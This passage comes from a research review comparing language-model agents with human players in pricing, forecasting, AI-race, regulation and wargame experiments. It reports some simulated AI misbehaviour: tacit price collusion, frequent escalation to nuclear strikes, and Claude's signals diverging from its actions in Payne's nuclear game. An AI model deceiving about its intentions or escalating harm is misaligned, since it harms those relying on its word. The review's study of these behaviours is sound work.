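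Human sellers can collude too. *Algorithmic Collusion in Cournot Duopoly Market* (2018) cites an experiment in which pairs of people chose how much to produce. After about 800 rounds, their median profit was 68.53, almost the 69.00 they would have earned by colluding perfectly. High prices among models are therefore a bias only if people in the same market would charge less. Lee's *Bertrand_AI* (2026) provides data suitable for this comparison, from an experiment in which three models replaced the people in an earlier pricing study.

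The agents in Fish and colleagues' experiment saw past prices and their own sales and profits, but not the formula, and couldn't communicate. Every prompt told them to maximise long-run profit. The first version repeated that goal, while the second mentioned that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. Prices ended above the competitive level with both prompts. They averaged 1.69 with the second, about halfway to the monopoly price, and were substantially higher with the first, sometimes above 1.92. When Fish and colleagues repeated the first version with GPT-5.2 in February 2026, the average was 1.79. They also report the same tendency, to varying degrees, in Claude and Gemini models.

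The difference between the two prompts is another case of prompt sensitivity. It didn't come from new information, because agents given the first prompt also answered correctly all 20 times they were asked whether a lower price would sell more.

### Goodwill, caution or calculation

The sellers might keep prices high out of goodwill towards each other, or because each expects undercutting to start a price war. Fish and colleagues found 239 sentences about price wars in the agents' notes, and 221 of them were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To test whether such notes affected prices, they rewound the games and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. This raised the agent's next price by 0.039 on average, while sentences about undercutting lowered it by 0.038. Both effects are small compared with the 0.45 gap between the competitive and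 monopoly prices.

The agents' fear of a price war also seems exaggerated. With the first prompt, if one seller cut its price by 0.10, the other typically lowered its own by only 0.01 in the next round, and by about 0.02 if the cut lasted. According to the demand formula, a seller that went from 1.92 to 1.66 and stayed there would earn about 39 a round instead of 34, even after a response of that size. This estimate is based on ordinary price changes, and a large cut might provoke a stronger response. But when an agent with the first prompt played against one with the second, the agent with the second prompt charged less and earned more. Even a cartel would also earn less at prices above 1.92 than at 1.92.

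The experiment therefore shows that the agents are sensitive to the prompt and probably too cautious. Skilled profit-seeking explains less of their behavior than the word "collusion" suggests. Goodwill isn't needed to explain the prices, but needless caution affects a forecast the same way goodwill would.

*Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026) argues that GPT-4 agents collude intentionally. The agents held prices above the competitive level, although sellers that always chose the most profitable response would have reached that level within six steps. This comparison doesn't show that GPT-4 could calculate the most profitable response.

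Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence of profit-seeking in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*. They varied the number of DeepSeek-R1 agents, how much the agents knew and how far ahead they were supposed to plan.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two short-sighted | about 0% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| Two patient | 22% |
| Two patient, one with less market data | 7% |
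| Three patient | 36% |
| Four patient | 11% |
| Five patient | 3% |

Prices fell to the competitive level when agents were told to care only about immediate profit, which suggests that goodwill was not what kept prices high. Most of the other results also fit the economic theory of collusion, in which sellers avoid undercutting each other because they expect to lose future profits if they do, though the high price with three sellers is an exception. The prompt set how much the agents valued future profits, so part of the effect may be that the model was following instructions. The table also shows how much a forecast could depend on whether a researcher simulates two identical sellers or five.

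The program around the model can matter just as much. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, studied a harsher market in which the cheapest seller gets every customer. Agents that set one price each round, and saw both sellers' full price history in the prompt, could keep prices high. Other agents received a summary of their own profits every 25 rounds and replied with a set of probabilities for different prices. When these agents competed with each other, prices moved towards the competitive level. These agents also earned more than conventional pricing programs by undercutting them while those programs were still learning, a skilled form of profit-seeking that benefits buyers.

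A model's default may also be hard to identify. In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) found that a pricing test was unusable with the newer GPT-6-Luna because fresh agents had no competitive default to return to.

### Forecasting prices

Price-forecasting experiments have a much better human baseline. In a design from 2009, six people predict a price for 50 rounds and earn more the closer they get. Their average prediction, A, also determines the price, apart from a little random noise. There are two versions:

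- positive feedback, as in a stock market: price = (20/21) × (A + 3)
- negative feedback, as in a crop market, where farmers who expect high prices plant more: price = (20/21) × (123 − A)

In both versions the price stays at 60 if everyone predicts 60. If they predict 70 on average, it becomes about 69.5 with positive feedback and 50.5 with negative feedback. Positive feedback therefore makes a wrong prediction nearly come true, while negative feedback makes the error obvious at once.

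del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes (2025), in *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?*, ran both versions with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The models reproduced the main pattern, following price trends with positive feedback but not with negative feedback. People usually reached 60 within ten rounds with negative feedback, GPT-4 in 10 to 15 and GPT-3.5 in about 25.

The models' strategies varied less than people's, as in the network experiment with Llama 4. With positive feedback, people split into two groups, one that started from the latest price and another that gradually adjusted its earlier predictions. No distinct group of models started from the latest price. How closely the models matched people also depended on the program's memory setting. GPT-4's behavior stabilized when the prompt included its reasoning from at least three earlier rounds, but not when it included only one, although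 it always saw the full price history.

The errors in these markets are not evidence of goodwill or selfishness, because no player gains by making another's forecast worse. They can still make a forecast too optimistic. In *Machine Spirits*, Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models in a similar stock market, where the asset was worth 60 but the price could rise to nearly 1,000. They counted a bubble when the price stayed above 300 for at least three rounds.

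| Forecasters | Markets with a bubble | Rounds from start to peak | Rounds for the price to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 83% | 15.6 | 3.2 |
| Qwen3 14B | 100% | 6.6 | 8.6 |
| o3 | 100% | 8.2 | 2.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 40% | 12.7 | 12.3 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0% | – | – |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | – | – |

The human figure comes from only six groups, five of which had a bubble. Ten of the 15 models never produced one. Some were weak models that failed to extrapolate trends, while others, such as Gemini 3 Flash, calculated that the asset was worth 60 and predicted exactly that every time. A simulation built on Gemini 3 Flash would therefore predict stable prices where people usually create a bubble, because the model is better at the task than they are.

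Mixing models changed the results. Saxena and colleagues ran a market of six different models 50 times, and bubbles appeared in about half the runs. Only two of the six had formed bubbles among copies of themselves. In another test, a single Gemini 3 Flash agent joined five copies of Qwen3 14B. It soon stopped predicting 60 and began to anticipate the others' forecasts, earning 536 points a round to their 388. Its skilled pursuit of profit made the price swings worse. An analyst who had tested Gemini only with copies of itself would have expected it to calm the market.

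## An AI development race played by people and by models

Each of the five governments considering a pact has to decide whether to hold back when the others might go ahead. The game closest to this decision, among those with a human baseline, is an AI development race between two companies. People played it for money in 2024 and 2025, and in 2026 researchers had seven language models play the same game.

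### The rules of the race

The game builds on a theoretical model, *To regulate or not* (2019), in which developers who skip safety procedures save money and move faster. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) simplified the model so that, in each round, two companies simultaneously choose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moves a company forward one step, and Unsafe moves it one and a half. Each company earns 1 point for the round if both choose Safe and 2 points if both choose Unsafe. If they choose differently, the Unsafe company earns 2.4 points and the Safe one earns 0.6.

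The race lasts at least five rounds. After round five and every later round, it ends with a probability of 20%, so the average is nine rounds and nobody knows in advance which will be the last. The company that is ahead at the end wins 100 points, or each gets 50 if they are level. But a winner can suffer a setback that wipes out everything it has earned, with this probability:

setback risk = maximum risk × share of rounds in which the company chose Unsafe

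The experimenters set the maximum risk at 10, 60 or 90%. A company that finishes behind gets no prize but runs no risk, and keeps its points from the rounds.

Suppose the maximum setback risk is 60% and the race ends after five rounds. Company A chooses Unsafe once and Safe four times, while company B always chooses Safe. A earns 2.4 + 4 = 6.4 points from the rounds and finishes half a step ahead, for a total of 106.4. Its setback risk is 60% × 1/5 = 12%, so its expected score is 0.88 × 106.4 = 93.6 points. B ends with 4.6. If A had also chosen Safe in every round, each company would have ended with 55.

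The table gives A's expected points in this and some other five-round races.

| Company A | Company B | Maximum risk 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Safe | Always Safe | 55 | 55 | 55 |
| Unsafe once | Always Safe | 104 | 94 | 87 |
| Always Unsafe | Always Safe | 101 | 45 | 11 |
| Always Unsafe | Always Unsafe | 54 | 24 | 6 |
| Safe once, then Unsafe | Always Unsafe | 8.6 | 8.6 | 8.6 |
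| Always Safe | Always Unsafe | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Against a rival that always plays Safe, the best of these plans is to take a half-step lead and then stop taking risks. Against a reckless rival, being equally reckless works best unless the maximum risk is 90%, in which case a company does better to fall half a step behind and let the rival face the setback.

Choosing Unsafe isn't always defection. Over an average race of nine rounds, two companies that always choose Safe get 59 points each. Two that always choose Unsafe can expect 68 × (1 − maximum risk) points each, which is 61 when the maximum risk is 10%. They do worse than two Safe companies only if the maximum risk is above about 13%. The game also has no public that an accident could hurt, so a company that chooses Safe is protecting itself or conceding something to its rival.

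### What people did

Teesside University said in its description of the project, *An empirical study of safe development behaviours*, that researchers had never used paid experiments of this kind to study AI risk. Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 completed the experiment. Each took the role of a stakeholder in a technology company and played one race against another participant for a prize of 100 points, worth £2. Everyone first had to pass a comprehension test, and 27 people had to leave after failing it five times.

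Fernández Domingos and Han registered two predictions before collecting data. They expected people to choose Safe more often with a maximum risk of 90% than with 60%, and they expected people's appetite for risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, to predict how often they chose Unsafe. The data supported neither prediction. People chose Unsafe 56% of the time at both levels of risk, and their choice of gamble barely predicted how often they did.

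The researchers then added the 10% version, in which people chose Unsafe 64% of the time. That is significantly more in a simple comparison, but the groups also differed in other ways. South Africans made up 69% of the 10% group, 23% of the 60% group and 43% of the 90% group. Nationality didn't significantly predict people's choices, so this imbalance may not matter much, but it could explain some of a difference as small as 8 points.

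In analyses that the researchers had not planned in advance, the strongest predictor of an Unsafe choice was the rival's previous move. If the rival had just chosen Unsafe, the odds that a player would do so more than doubled, enough to raise a 50% chance to about 70%. This pattern fits the conditional cooperation that people show in other games, but it doesn't prove that the rival's move caused the response, since both players' moves depend on everything that happened earlier in the race.

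The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In the fullest analysis, players who were ahead were less likely to choose Unsafe after a round in which both players had chosen Safe, but this estimate was barely significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant without a control for the player's first move (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe themselves, the estimates suggest that those who were ahead were slightly more likely to choose it again.

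People also responded to risk far less than theory predicts. Fernández Domingos and Han simulated a population of simple strategies, such as "always Unsafe" or "start Safe, then copy the rival", in which successful strategies spread. When success strongly affected which strategies spread, nearly all play was Unsafe at 10% and 60% risk and nearly all was Safe at 90%. The simulation came closest to the human data when success had almost no influence. At 90% risk, a forecast based on the theory would have overestimated how often people played Safe by more than 50 percentage points.

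### Seven models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had copies of each model race each other 30 times, ten times at each level of risk. They compared the first five rounds with the first five rounds of the races played by people. If Safe counts as the cooperative choice, a model's prosocial bias is the human rate of Unsafe play minus the model's rate.

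| Player | Unsafe choices, rounds 1–5 | Bias towards Safe (points) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 56% | – |
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | +39 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | +34 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | +23 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | +2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73% | −17 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 83% | −27 |

The seventh model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, fell between the other two Gemini models. Two small OpenAI models with similar names were 37 points apart, which also suggests that behaviour can change a lot between versions.

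Claude Opus 5's choices varied widely with the level of risk. The model chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%, and its average of 33% implies that it almost never did at 60% either. It chose Unsafe about 36 percentage points more often than people did at the lowest risk and about 56 points less often at the two higher ones, so a single correction of 23 points would be wrong at every level. Opus also chose whichever option would earn the pair more points if both companies stuck to it, which was Unsafe only when the maximum risk was below 13%. The results don't show whether it calculated this or simply treated 10% as a small risk.

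Other models also reacted to risk quite differently from people. The figures in the next table cover whole races for the models and round two onwards for people.

| Player | Unsafe at maximum risk 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
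| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |

Gemini 3 Flash is within three points of people at 90% but 36 points too high at 10%, so a researcher who tested only the 90% version would have found a good match.

Raising the maximum risk is roughly what a liability law would do, since it makes a reckless winner more likely to lose everything. Raising it from 10% to 90% lowered Unsafe play by about 8 points among people, 46 points in Gemini 3 Flash and nearly 100 in Claude Opus 5, but hardly changed it in the two GPT models. A simulated liability law could therefore appear to nearly eliminate Unsafe play or to have almost no effect, depending on the model. The agents that Sreedhar and colleagues tested in public goods games also exaggerated the effects of policies, but at least got the direction right.

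### The right average for the wrong reasons

GPT-5.4-nano comes within two points of the human average overall and within seven points at each level of risk. It would pass most of the checks researchers usually run, so its individual races are worth examining.

Pham and colleagues ran 760 human and model records through a clustering program, which groups similar records without being told what to look for. Each record contained both players' moves in the first five rounds and the gap between them. The program found eleven common patterns. All eleven occurred among people, while every Claude Opus 5 record fell into two of them and 95% of GPT-5-nano's fell into three. But 52% of GPT-5.4-nano's records fitted none of the patterns, compared with 13% of all records.

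GPT-5.4-nano's play varied, but mostly not in the ways that people's did. To find out what each population responded to, Pham and colleagues trained a program to predict a player's next Unsafe choice from the player's last move, the rival's last move, the gap, the level of risk and the round number. The rival's last move accounted for 48% of the weight in the predictions for people, but only 7% for GPT-5.4-nano, and none of the other factors predicted the model's choices well.

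These percentages need some care, because the program was bad at predicting people too. It averaged 54% accuracy on people's Safe and Unsafe choices and 53% on GPT-5.4-nano's, while guessing would average 50%, so the 48% is a large share of a weak signal. But Fernández Domingos and Han found the same response to rivals by a different method, while GPT-5.4-nano's choices look close to random. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues also found that some scores improved when they added random players to their simulation of Spanish students.

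Pham and colleagues sorted the human records into four broad types and assigned each model's records to the nearest one. GPT-5.4-nano was the only model with records in all four. This is only weak evidence that it plays like people, because the method assigns every record to some type, however poor the fit, and the records of a player who chose at random would probably fall into several.

Claude Sonnet 5 looks more human on this question, with 51% of the predictive weight on the rival's last move, but it was also 34 points more cautious than people. The 51% may be partly an artefact, as a similar figure for Claude Opus 5 certainly is. Two copies of Opus facing the same risk nearly always make the same choice, so the rival's last move indicates the level of risk, and the program can use either one to predict the next choice.

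Pham and colleagues report one similarity between people and models. In both groups, winners chose Unsafe more often than losers, by 16 percentage points among people and about 20 among models. But the rules guarantee such a gap. A player can gain half a step on a rival only by choosing Unsafe, so the winner is always the player who chose it more often.

Suppose two companies commit to safe development and one switches to Unsafe in round three. Judging by the human data, the other will probably follow, and a single breach can start a run of reckless play. A simulation with two GPT-5.4-nano agents would roughly match people's overall rate of Unsafe choices but miss how risk-taking spreads, because one agent's breach would make little difference to what the other did.

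### Checking whether a model follows the game

A model can choose Safe or Unsafe in the correct format without keeping track of the race. Pham and colleagues therefore gave one small model, Qwen2.5 7B, a comprehension audit of 41 questions, each asked in several wordings, and collected 685 answers.

| What the question tested | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Points for a single round | 100% |
| Recalling the rules | 97% |
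| Working out the final score | 53% |
| Reconstructing the current state of the race | 37% |
| Updating the state after a move | 22% |
| Calculating an expected payoff | 17% |

The model answered questions about the rules correctly but couldn't apply them over several rounds. This wasn't apparent from its races, where it chose Unsafe 52% of the time, compared with 58% for people from round two onwards. On that average alone, it would have passed as a reasonable stand-in for people. Fontana and colleagues had asked their models similar questions about the prisoner's dilemma, but many simulation studies don't check whether the model understands the game.

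Pham and colleagues then added a card to the prompt that listed the immediate points, progress and risk for each combination of moves. Unsafe play rose from 52% to 61%, though with 30 races in each version, some of the increase could be chance. If the rise is real, the model had been cautious partly because it hadn't worked out these numbers, and a researcher could easily have mistaken that caution for concern about safety.

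The wording of the story also affected play. When Pham and colleagues retold the race in eight settings, with the same rules and with the randomness turned off, Unsafe play by the same model ranged from 0 to about 33%. They also replaced the words Safe and Unsafe with the letters P and Q. Six of the settings produced different play from an abstract version of the game when P stood for Safe, but none did when Q stood for Safe. Pham and colleagues treat this only as a warning, because the model failed the comprehension test in these versions and the design didn't fully separate the effect of the letters from other differences between runs.

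The audit covered only Qwen, which isn't one of the seven models compared with people. The larger models may well understand the race better, but nobody checked. Human participants had to pass a test before playing, and models could easily be given the same test. Passing wouldn't make a model's choices human, but it would rule out misunderstanding as an explanation for them.

Descriptions of the players had an even stronger effect than the story. In the models tested with a scale of six personas, Unsafe play was 50 to 98 percentage points higher for the most daring executive than for the most cautious. People's measured appetite for risk had almost no relation to their play in this experiment (a correlation of −0.015). A prompt that describes an executive as a risk-taker therefore in effect instructs the model to choose Unsafe, and doesn't reproduce how people who like risk played.

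### From a £2 prize to an AI company

An analyst who ran this race only on GPT-5-nano might report that AI companies will mostly develop safely without regulation. The same race run on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with identical rules, payoffs and companies, would suggest a crisis. At a minimum, a simulated AI race needs to be run on several models and compared with human players before anyone draws policy conclusions from it.

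The human comparison also has limits. The players were 28 years old on average and were risking a couple of pounds on a 20-minute task. The head of an AI company answers to investors, employees and regulators, can talk to rivals, and may be risking other people's lives as well as the company's money. Governments differ from the players even more. Fernández Domingos and Han conclude that policy should reduce competitive pressure, but every participant had one rival and the same prize, so the experiment can't show how much more safely people would act if they had less to gain from winning.

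The race game is more useful for a narrower question, whether restraint by one company spreads to others. UChicago Harris, the University of Chicago's public policy school, describes a theoretical model in which a company that convincingly commits to slower, safer development leads its competitors to slow down too. The human data fit this to some extent, because people were more likely to choose Safe after their rival had. Researchers could use a simulation to explore how such a commitment should work, but only if its agents respond to rivals roughly as people do, so GPT-5.4-nano would be a poor choice despite its nearly perfect average.

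Real races also have more than two competitors. In races of three to five companies, GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe 84 to 87% of the time, compared with 54% in pairs. The payoffs and the length of the prompt changed along with the number of players, so Pham and colleagues don't attribute the difference to group size. Neither study has human data for these larger races. An analyst simulating five governments therefore couldn't assume from the good match with human choices in pairs that the model would also match people in a larger group.

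### Simulated regulators and lawmakers

The race game is unusual in having a human baseline. *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2025), for example, compared its simulation only with game theory. In that simulation, a user decides whether to adopt an AI system, a developer whether to follow safety rules, and a regulator whether to enforce them. The developer loses 0.5 points for following the rules and 1.5 if caught breaking them. The regulator earns 4 points if the user adopts the system, and loses either 0.5 or 5 for enforcing the rules.

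In one version of the game, the regulator's record is public, so users adopt AI only if the regulator enforces the rules. When developers comply, enforcement then earns the regulator 4 − 0.5 = 3.5 points if its cost is low and 4 − 5 = −1 if its cost is high, while a lenient regulator gets nothing. Publishing the record should therefore help only when the cost is low. In games played once, GPT-4o agents became more trusting and compliant at both costs. Mistral Large agents mostly ended up, at both costs, with users who refused AI, developers who broke the rules and regulators who let them. Each model's results matched the theory in one of the two cases, and the two sets of results support opposite decisions about whether to publish the record.

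Buscemi and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o's departures from theory reflect real attitudes to AI in its training data. That is possible, but we can't distinguish a realistic departure from a mistake without people playing the same game. The results changed again in ten-round games, where GPT-4o's developers and regulators started out cooperative and became less so, while cooperation among Mistral's agents dipped and then recovered. *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025) uses a similar game but adds commentators who investigate developers' claims. This makes the simulation richer but also adds a role that the model could play inaccurately.

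Other projects simulate policymaking or the effects of policy. *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026) proposes using simulations to help officials compare options early on, but never to replace their judgement. *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* (2026) uses agents to study how insurance might affect companies' adoption of AI. For both purposes, the size of an effect matters as much as its direction, and the liability example suggests that models can get the size badly wrong.

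In *NomicLaw* (2025), agents propose and vote on rules for four dilemmas in AI governance. An agent gets 10 points if its proposal wins, and agents get 5 each for a tie. The researchers acknowledge that this setup leaves out most of the procedure and politics of real lawmaking. The scoring also rewards deadlock. If five agents all vote for their own proposals, the vote is tied and each gets 5 points, whereas taking turns to win would give them an average of 2. Selfish agents would have good reason never to pass a law, so agreement on rules could be a sign of prosocial bias or of a failure to notice the incentive.

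## Simulated military crises

Language-model agents have often escalated simulated military crises with little provocation in studies since 2024. If real governments are more careful, these simulations have a negative prosocial bias, and an analyst who trusted them would predict too many wars. But few of the studies include a human baseline, and the one with the most alarming results does not.

### Eight nations and a neutral start

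Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues simulated eight fictional nations over 14 days in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), with one model playing all eight. Each day, every nation sent messages and chose up to three other actions from a list of 27, ranging from trade agreements to nuclear attack. GPT-3.5 then summarised the consequences for the next day's prompts.

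Each action added points to a nation's escalation score, which the agents never saw: −2 for de-escalation, 0 for keeping the status quo, 4 for posturing, 12 for non-violent escalation, 28 for violence and 60 for a nuclear strike. A nation therefore needs 30 acts of de-escalation to offset one nuclear strike, and it can have a positive score even if most of its actions are peaceful.

Even in a scenario with no prior attack, the average score with GPT-3.5 rose from 10 to 26. All five models built up their armed forces, although they could have disarmed. Nuclear strikes were rare, making up about 0.2% of actions for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, or about one strike per run for GPT-3.5. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never launched any.

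The base version of GPT-4 was far more violent, with nuclear strikes making up 7% of its actions. It once justified a strike by saying "We have it! Let's use it." This reverses the pattern in several small games, where base models had cooperated more than aligned ones, but it may reflect erratic play more than hostility. An agent choosing uniformly at random from the list of actions would use each one 3.7% of the time.

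### Turning escalation down

In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) reran the neutral scenario with the small model Mistral 7B and tried some simple changes.

| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.4 | – |
| Advice summarised from research on escalation | 5.9 | 8% |
| Private notes on balancing goals and risks | 4.6 | 28% |
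| Temperature lowered from 1 to 0.01 | 3.3 | 48% |
| Private notes on de-escalation | 2.8 | 57% |

The effect of temperature suggests that some of the escalation was accidental. A random choice can lower the score by at most 2 points but can raise it by 60, so more randomness tends to raise the score.

Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. They tested only one model and didn't measure whether the nations achieved their goals, but their results give some support to that view for an AI adviser, because its users can instruct it to look for peaceful options. The same results are a problem for forecasting, because fewer than 50 words in the prompt more than halved the escalation score, and without a human baseline nobody can say which version is closer to how governments behave.

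### The same crisis with 214 experts

Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) provide a human baseline in *Human vs. Machine*. They ran a wargame with 214 national security experts in 48 teams, then had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o play it separately. In the scenario, an American carrier group faces a crowd of Chinese militia boats near the Taiwan Strait, and each team advises the US president. In the first move, the team recommends a response and sets rules for using a new AI weapon. Before the second move, the weapon misfires and causes Chinese casualties, and the team decides what to do next. The two moves offer 21 possible actions in total.

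A single model simulated each team by writing a discussion among six players and then their decision. For 16 of the 21 actions, GPT-3.5 showed no statistically significant difference from the experts in how often it chose the action. The same was true of 10 actions for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. The real numbers of matches could be lower, because 48 teams may be too few to reveal some differences.

In the first move, the simulated teams were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to let the AI weapon select targets. The president's orders put protecting American lives first and avoiding escalation third. Adding these orders to the prompt made GPT-3.5 more likely to fire on the Chinese boats.

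The clearest sign of a negative bias is how often early restraint was followed by aggression. Among expert teams that took de-escalatory actions in the first move, 65% took aggressive ones in the second, compared with 73% for GPT-4, 85% for GPT-3.5 and 86% for GPT-4o. This is a bias of −8 to −21 percentage points. The gap for GPT-4 is well within the margin of error, and the other two are only just outside it.

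Unlike the experts, who argued with one another, the simulated players made short statements and rarely disagreed. Lamparth and colleagues call this "farcical harmony". It persisted even when the prompt stressed that the players had to reach agreement through discussion. Describing every player as a strict pacifist or an aggressive sociopath did not significantly change their decisions, whereas descriptions of the players had drastically changed behaviour in the AI race.

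Harmony within the team didn't lead to restraint towards China. When the models wrote out a discussion before deciding, their choices became more aggressive. This brought GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 closer to the experts but made GPT-4o more aggressive than them. An agreeable team may be more dangerous, because nobody objects to a hawkish proposal, though the experiment didn't test this.

### Students and models over two rounds

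In *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026) compared six newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with groups of students on American MBA programmes. The four scenarios were a Middle East crisis, a US–China–Taiwan crisis, a dispute over the Arctic and a wildfire in the United States. In each round, the players chose one economic, one security and one political action for each country or organisation.

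The models made the same choice as the students 25 to 54% of the time in the first round and 16 to 33% in the second. Each choice had three to six options, so random picks would agree 17 to 33% of the time, about as often as the models did in the second round.

Solopova and colleagues interpret the decline as a sign that models and people update their strategies differently, but two features of the design could also explain it. The students discussed the first round's results before choosing again, while the prompt asked the models for both rounds of choices at once, so they had no results to react to. The second round also left out the wildfire, where agreement was highest.

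Both students and models chose more severe actions in the second round, so the increase alone is not evidence of bias. The models mostly justified their choices in terms of stability, cooperation and managing risk, even as those choices became harsher. Their explanations therefore made them seem more peaceful than they were.

### Three models on the nuclear ladder

In *AI Arms and Influence* (February 2026), Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead two nuclear-armed states loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played six games against each rival and one against itself, for 21 games and 329 turns in total.

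In each turn, the model first assessed the situation and its opponent, then predicted the opponent's next move, and finally chose a public signal and an action. The signal announced what the model intended to do, but the action could be different. Both sides chose at the same time and saw each other's signals and actions only afterwards.

The actions came from a ladder of 30 options, adapted from one that the strategist Herman Kahn published in 1965. The models saw descriptions of the options but not the numbers.

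| Type of option | Number of options | Hidden values | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concession or withdrawal | 8 | −95 to −5 | Complete surrender |
| Return to pre-crisis positions | 1 | 0 | – |
| Diplomatic, economic and conventional pressure | 11 | 3 to 100 | Full-scale conventional assault |
| Nuclear threshold | 5 | 125 to 450 | Tactical strike on a military target (450) |
| Nuclear campaign | 4 | 575 to 950 | Threat to destroy major cities (850) |
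| Strategic nuclear war | 1 | 1,000 | Attack on population centres |

The side with the higher action generally gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a lead of five points won the game. Nuclear-level actions also had a 5 to 15% chance of being carried out one to three rungs higher than intended.

The simulation separated what a model announced from what it did, which made it possible to measure deception. At low levels of escalation, Claude did what it had announced 84% of the time. In the middle of the escalation ladder, from 200 to 500, it went further than it had announced 70% of the time. A test of whether simulated governments keep their word could therefore produce opposite results in a minor dispute and a serious crisis.

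Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95% of games. This figure is probably too high, because it counts every action valued at 450 or more, including two that only threaten a strategic strike. Accidents could also raise a lesser action to 450 or above. Full nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and accidents twice escalated lesser nuclear actions by GPT-5.2 to full war.

No model chose any of the eight concessions, even when it was losing badly. The mildest action any model took was to return all forces to their pre-crisis positions. This accounted for 6.9% of choices, so the models did sometimes show restraint.

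### Did the rules invite escalation?

In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) had AI players lead two nuclear-armed nations in a border dispute. They answer the title's question with "We don't know." The design of the games is one obvious possible cause.

In Payne's game, one side's territorial gain is the other's loss. Two leaders who both back down avoid military losses and the risk of mutual destruction, but neither gains territory, so the score offers no joint gain like the one that rewards cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. A leader who concedes alone loses territory. The prompts also discourage concessions. One warns that backing down will make allies defect, and another states that success "requires decisive nuclear action". Payne suggests that training may have made models unable to capitulate, or that they treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation,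 but a simpler explanation is that conceding was usually a bad move.

GPT-5.2's behaviour in other settings supports this. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 76 crisis scenarios, each as a single question with no score and "no escalation" among the answers. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), Touchent told models that their leaders expected them to win a game in which launching guaranteed victory and the enemy couldn't retaliate.

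| Setting | How often GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons |
|---|---|
| Single questions without a score | under 2% of answers |
| Payne's crises without a deadline | 17% of games |
| Payne's crises with a deadline | 100% of games |
| Told to win, with launching always the winning move | 93–100% of runs |

The rows aren't strictly comparable, since a game gives a model many chances to use a weapon and Payne's figures include the two threats, but the pattern is still clear. Payne attributes the jump between the middle rows to time pressure, but the scenarios with deadlines also had more extreme stakes, such as the overthrow of the government. An analyst who had run only the open-ended crises would have concluded that GPT-5.2 was cautious.

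The rules alone can't explain the results, because models responded differently to the same rules. In one of Payne's scenarios, two copies of GPT-5.2 played 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling, while Claude and Gemini escalated to a threat against cities within 16 turns. In Touchent's game, launching always guaranteed victory, but Claude Opus 4.6 launched in 90% of runs when it was losing and in none when it was level or ahead.

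In some wargames a model also acts as referee, as GPT-3.5 did for Rivera and colleagues. In *Position*, Matlin (2026) warns of "escalation-through-adjudication" in such games, because a model's wording determines both what the players attempt and what happens as a result.

### Did the models follow the strategists?

Rivera and colleagues also suggest, but didn't test, that the models may have learned to escalate from the work of international relations scholars, who write more about how conflicts escalate than about how they calm down.

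Payne considers a related objection, that the models imitated the Cold War because the simulated states were based on it. If so, Payne argues, the models should all have managed their crises carefully and stopped short of nuclear use, as the superpowers did. This is a good argument that the models weren't imitating Cold War events. It is a weaker argument that they weren't imitating what strategists wrote, because some of that literature treats tactical nuclear weapons as usable, as the models did.

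There is better evidence that training text shapes these decisions in some way. When Jensen and colleagues changed only the name of the country in a scenario, models chose a nuclear threat or strike 10% of the time for the United States and 31% for North Korea. Some answers for China cited its policy of never using nuclear weapons first. In Touchent's experiment, an instruction to reason in Japanese instead of English cut Claude Sonnet 4.6's launch rate from 93% to 37%, with the rest of the prompt still in English. Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons dwells more on the victims.

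None of this shows that strategic literature in particular makes models aggressive. The effect of Japanese appeared in only some of the models, and the country results could reflect news reports as easily as scholarship. For now, the evidence that rules and instructions drive escalation is much stronger.

### A crisis nobody has played

The historical record is a poor baseline for Payne's 95%. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but no real leader has faced a crisis in which the more aggressive side automatically gains territory. History is also a biased sample, as Payne points out, because a crisis that ended in nuclear war might have left nobody to study it. A better baseline would be people playing the same game for points, who might use nuclear weapons as often as the models did. Without that comparison, even the direction of the models' bias is unknown.

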